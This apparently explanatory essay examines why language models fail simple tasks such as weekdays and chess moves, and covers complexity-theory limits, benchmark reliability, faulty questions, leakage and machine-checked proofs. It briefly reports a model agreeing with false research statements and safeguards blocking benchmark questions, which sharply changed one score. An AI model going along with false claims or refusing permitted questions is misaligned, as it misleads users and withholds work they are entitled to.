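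The proven limits don't explain a wrong weekday. Finding one requires a remainder on division by 7, which circuits of constant depth can compute even for a number with thousands of digits. From right to left, the digits count 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 times towards the remainder, and then the pattern repeats. For an interval of 28,189 days, this gives

9×1 + 8×3 + 1×2 + 8×6 + 2×4 = 91 = 13×7,

so the remainder is zero. All five multiplications can happen at once.

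The leap-year rules don't change this. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, which contain 146,097 days, or exactly 20,871 weeks. Each year has one of 14 possible calendars, because it can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. A table assigning one of these calendars to each of the 400 years would cover every date and take up a tiny part of a model with billions of parameters. The sixty-day cycle is also within TC⁰, although some of the models Han and Liu tested hardly ever got it right.

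A small number of states is not enough to make tracking easy, as the five cups show. Nine squares that can each hold a cross, a nought or nothing have 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, so a table could give the right move for every tic-tac-toe position. Sotala's sliding puzzle has 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 60,480 arrangements, but a list of sliding moves of unlimited length might well be as hard to follow as the cups. The limits don't apply to these two games as people actually posed them, because tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves and the sliding puzzle has a 15-move solution.

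Dates and small boards have so few possible states that a lack of capacity is not a plausible explanation for models' errors. Finiteness alone would be a weak argument for a larger game such as chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to store in any table.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote out its moves when it failed Sotala's puzzle, so a limit on a single forward pass couldn't explain that failure. Counting identical letters is another task within TC⁰, because threshold gates can count, yet half of the models Dai and Fan tested had a counting limit of 50 letters or fewer. These errors must come from what the models learned or how they ran, which the theorems don't cover.

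### Must every model fail beyond some complexity?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make the much broader claim that a transformer can't correctly do a task that takes more work than the model does in processing the prompt. They estimate that a transformer performs roughly N² × d operations to process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, regardless of what the tokens are. Their theorem is that a model given a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, "will unavoidably hallucinate".

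The argument is correct for a single pass, which can perform only a limited number of operations. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt tested. If a prompt of that length required more operations than that before the first word of the answer, the model could not perform them all.

But a model's answer usually takes many passes, so a limit on the work per token doesn't by itself limit the work per answer. In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compared the paper's argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The small Llama model has about 3.2 billion parameters and does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so every token of the answer adds at least 6.4 billion operations.

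Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for thinking that reasoning models have the same limits. The first is that each step still has the same complexity, which again confuses the complexity of one step with that of the whole answer. The second is that the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. That is a real constraint, but it comes from budgets and context lengths, and it shrinks when a company allows more tokens. They also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, but a model reading its own notes is much like a series of models passing notes along.

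The proof has another gap. It relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems can't be solved within a given time, but a task isn't necessarily one of them just because its usual method is slow. Sikka and Sikka use matrix multiplication as an example because the school method takes about n³ steps, but faster methods have existed since 1969. One of the proofs in OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to just above 2.25.

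Their argument about checking answers is partly right. They claim that one model can't generally verify another's work, because verification is often at least as hard as the task itself. hwayne replied that checking can be much easier than solving, as with a sudoku. But there is no known quick way to check their main example, that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. They assume this check requires comparing all 19!/2 routes, about 6 × 10¹⁶, but the best exact methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, multiplied by a modest factor. For 20 cities, 2ⁿ is about a million.

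A different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) applies to every computable model, however long it runs. Suppose someone numbers all possible models and defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain mistakes on problems a model can compute, which include questions about weekdays and short lists. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that, given enough good training data, the unavoidable errors can be so rare that they hardly matter.

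### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many limits in computer science depend on assumptions, and one widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. The strong version made a more precise claim about longer conditions.

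OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a refutation that one of the company's internal Claude models found.

None of the limits on transformers described above depends on either hypothesis. The TC⁰ bound and the composition bounds need no such assumption, and the five-cup result needs only TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ. Merrill and Sabharwal also concluded that one pass can't solve problems like 3-SAT in general if TC⁰ differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in slightly less than exponential time is still far from showing that constant-depth circuits can solve it.

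The new algorithm also shows how far a theorem about growing inputs can be from practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proven bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Some results about the speed of transformers did lose their support. Sikka and Sikka cite *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023), in which Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde argued that attention time must grow with the square of the text's length. Their proof assumed the strong hypothesis. Because that hypothesis failed, the proof no longer rules out a faster exact method, though one may still be impossible. A faster method would process long prompts in less time, but it would compute the same attention and leave the model's answers unchanged.

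## Comparisons with benchmark scores

The leading models of 2026 answer almost every question correctly on some of the hardest tests. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent early in the year, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But at its error rate on the Lichess leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of 40-move chess games.

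These results are compatible because a benchmark score is an average over one set of questions. It doesn't show which questions the model fails, whether the model would fail them again, or how well it does on easier questions of another kind.

### Repeated success

Suppose two models both score 95 per cent on a benchmark. One always fails the same 5 per cent of the questions, while the other has a 5 per cent chance of failing any question on each attempt. The difference appears only when someone asks each question more than once.

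| Measure | Fixed errors (%) | Random errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95 | 95 |
| Right at least once in ten attempts | 95 | Nearly 100 |
| Right ten times in a row | 95 | 60 |
| Right by a majority of three attempts | 95 | 99.3 |

Ten independent attempts, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, will all succeed about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Researchers call the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts pass@k, and the share it gets right every time pass^k. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of getting it right at least once and pᵏ of getting it right every time. Averaging these probabilities over all questions gives the expected pass@k and pass^k. For a model with an average score of a, pass^k can be as low as aᵏ, if the model is equally likely to get each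 question right, or as high as a, if it gets the same questions wrong every time and the rest always right.

Random errors are easier to repair than fixed ones because voting removes most of them, as it did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Voting doesn't remove fixed errors, but a user who knows which questions trigger them can avoid those questions.

Real models can fail some tasks on every run and others only on some runs. On a leaderboard from the web-software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 21 tasks three times each and succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, or 92 per cent. It failed one task on all three runs. The other two failures were on tasks that it solved on other runs, so it solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks (86 or 90 per cent) every time.

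*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that the more a reasoning model's scores varied between benchmarks, the less they tended to vary between runs of the same benchmark.

Partial credit can also give a model a high average when few of its answers are fully correct. Honkaku-Bench's *A benchmark for honkaku (本格) deduction* scored models on 70 murder mysteries. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67.7 per cent, but only 17.1 per cent of its solutions were perfect. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2 per cent. These tasks are long and difficult, so the low scores mostly reflect incomplete work and are weak evidence about simple slips.

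### Reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, succeed repeatedly at the same task. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each model five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, in which simulated airline customers ask for a booking change or a refund.

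Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With enough runs, the model with fixed errors in the example above would score 1 and the model with random errors would score 0.81.

All the models had low consistency, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Rounding differences and the load on a shared server can still change an answer. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording the instructions changed many models' results, but most models coped well when a tool failed. Over two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

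That last finding depends partly on how reliability is defined. The overall score also rewards an agent for taking the same steps and using the same resources each time, so an agent that solved every task but varied its steps would lose points. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy. It also made the agents' stated confidence look more justified, since a wrong answer key makes a model that is rightly confident look overconfident.

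### Faulty questions

Once models score about 95 per cent on a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

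The table gives the average number of errors per model on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Errors before cleaning | Errors after | Share caused by the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 184 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91 |
| Object counting | 191 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 24 |
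| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10 |

Researchers compared errors caused by faulty questions with models' real errors on 14 text benchmarks. Faulty questions caused most of the errors on eight of them, but some real errors remained on all 14. A few of these real errors followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils among buses with 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20 per cent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event over 85 per cent of the time.

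Vendrow and colleagues report results suggesting that larger models do close the gap between capability and reliability, although they write that larger models don't seem to. The overall error rate was 6.88 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 2.40 per cent for the August version of GPT-4o. It was 4.02 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 1.91 per cent for the 405-billion one, and 0.75 per cent for o1 at high effort. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that more capable models were more reliable.

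The study covers models available in January 2025, so it gives no error rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. It would also need more questions to rank models that good, because rare errors may not appear in a small sample.

Later audits of harder tests also found that many apparent model errors came from the tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and traced 63 per cent of the error cases they audited to the benchmarks. The leading models scored close to full marks once the flaws were corrected. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K had passed unchanged into newer benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that Epoch AI had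 too little information to judge another four.

Benchmark scores can also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that can block or divert a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, under one treatment of refusals and 55.56 per cent under another.

### Leaked questions and practice

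Faulty questions usually make a score too low, but leakage, where a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, makes it too high. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI says it suspects that a test of factual recall leaked into the training data of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

One protection is to write new questions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions that a program generated from simulated games. The first six moves on each side are random, which takes the game away from known openings. The chess engine Stockfish then plays at a randomly chosen strength. The program looks for positions where Stockfish missed the only good move and discards those where that move is an obvious capture. The model receives the position as text and must submit exactly the right move.

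When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model reached 40 per cent. Epoch AI also gave five chess players 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each got 75 per cent. A player rated 2265 got 50 per cent, one rated 1700 got 47, and one with an online rating of 2000 got 40. With so few puzzles, each score has a margin of error of around 20 points. Models averaged 5.4 points lower on the players' puzzles than on the full set, so those puzzles were also slightly harder.

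The launch scores are now a year old, and some of the failures in early runs were unrelated to chess. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Epoch AI added a reminder to continue and reran every model it could. The puzzles are difficult, but they are useful here because their positions appeared nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

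Even when a test uses new positions, a company can still train its model on chess puzzles in general. Researchers at Princeton went further with Queen, a small language model that contains a network taken from a chess engine. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has a rating of 2697, but without the engine's network the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The researchers disclosed their use of the engine, but Queen's rating still illustrates that a high score on one known task may be poor evidence of a model's other abilities.

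For this reason, Epoch AI released a second test in July 2026 and kept the game secret. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, the positions or the models' answers, so a company can't easily prepare for the test. But outsiders can't check the test for faulty questions, which have been common in public benchmarks. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a company's closed model means sending the positions to that company's servers.

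### Do simple tasks improve with general capability?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 a year later. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both at 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first.

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and everyday situations involving space, time and social cues. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a model answers 213 six-option questions five times, and its score is the average. Nine people who each answered 25 of the questions averaged 83.7 per cent. The later scores in this table come from Doroshenko, who tracks such leaderboards, and from *SimpleBench* (2026), in which the browser company Tabbit recorded the leaderboard on 8 September.

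| Model | SimpleBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

The best model's error rate fell from 58.3 to 13.4 per cent in two years. Scores on simple questions have clearly risen along with general capability. It is harder to tell how closely the two are linked, because almost any two measures of AI rose over this period. GPT-6 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but scores three points lower on SimpleBench, a difference of about six questions.

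Claude Fable 5.1's lead over people is just as small, and nine participants are too few to settle which is better. The models also had a hint, because their prompt included an instruction to pick "the most realistic answer", which users are unlikely to add when they ask a chatbot whether to walk to the car wash. SimpleBench reports an average, so a model that scores 86.6 per cent could have answered anywhere from 49 to 86.6 per cent of the questions correctly all five times.

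These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Epoch AI has tested some of these newer models on the board game Earthborne Rangers. In a mid-2026 report, it found that models handled tactics poorly and saw no evidence that they had become better at learning during play. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models, Neon and Carbon, have since become the first to improve substantially over ten games. Models also improved quickly at the strategy game Slay the Spire. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that leading models, which could barely win a few months earlier, won over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest.

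The largest jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve every game, but each leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra has now scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent in another set-up, where the software also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run used a lower effort setting, so more thinking doesn't explain the improvement. Much of the remaining failure in the standard set-up therefore seems to come from losing this reasoning between requests.

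Models have not improved at everything. Claude Opus 5 lost count of identical letters much sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and in TTT-Bench the reasoning models scored much lower on small board games than on school mathematics.

### Why a checked proof can be trusted

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

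A model that makes occasional slips can still produce a long proof, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can retry each one until it passes. Errors make the work slower and more expensive, but they don't reach the finished proof. Without this checking, if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about e⁻¹⁷, or one in 24 million.

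Checking also changes which measure of success matters. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1 per cent of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

and the checker picks out the valid one. A mathematician with a checker needs a high pass@k. Someone who asks a chatbot once for the weekday of a deadline, and doesn't check, needs a high success rate on a single attempt. Someone who does this every week needs a high pass^k. The same model can be excellent by the mathematician's measure and unsatisfactory by the others.

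Lean can't supply the ideas, however. More attempts wouldn't help a model that had practically no chance of finding a valid proof, so the result is evidence of mathematical ability. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. Once they have, an error in the model's reasoning can't make the theorem false. The false proofs that models offered for altered theorems could fool a reader, but they would not have passed such a check.

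Most of the simple tasks also have a checker, such as a calendar library or a chess program, that is much easier to run. The contrast between work on the Riemann hypothesis and a wrong weekday is therefore partly due to one system checking its work while the other doesn't.

### Overstated ability or shrinking exceptions?

Simple failures give critics a reason to say that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Benchmark questions usually contain everything the model needs and have one right answer, while everyday questions may leave out a condition or assume something false. Companies also have a strong incentive to do well on benchmarks. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the olympiad problems but went along with more than a quarter of the false research statements, which a user could not have predicted from its olympiad score.

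The opposing view is that these failures are a shrinking set of exceptions, chosen because models fail on them. The unpuzzles, for instance, were edited until large models got them wrong. Selection on social media is even stronger. If people asked a model a billion simple questions a day and it got 99.99 per cent of them right, it would still make 100,000 mistakes that people could post. People could therefore keep posting embarrassing examples at almost the same rate even if the error rate fell a hundredfold.

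The trends support this second view, at least for the kinds of question researchers have kept testing. Some of the improvement may come from training on questions that became famous, but that can't easily explain better play at games a model has to learn as it goes. The trends don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because trick questions and murder mysteries aren't a random sample of what people ask.

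The critics are right, more narrowly, that a language model's score on hard problems is weaker evidence about how it will do on easy ones than the same score would be for a person. People who can solve olympiad problems can nearly always say how many days are in a fortnight, because they learned the easy skill on the way to the hard one, but a language model didn't have to learn them in that order.
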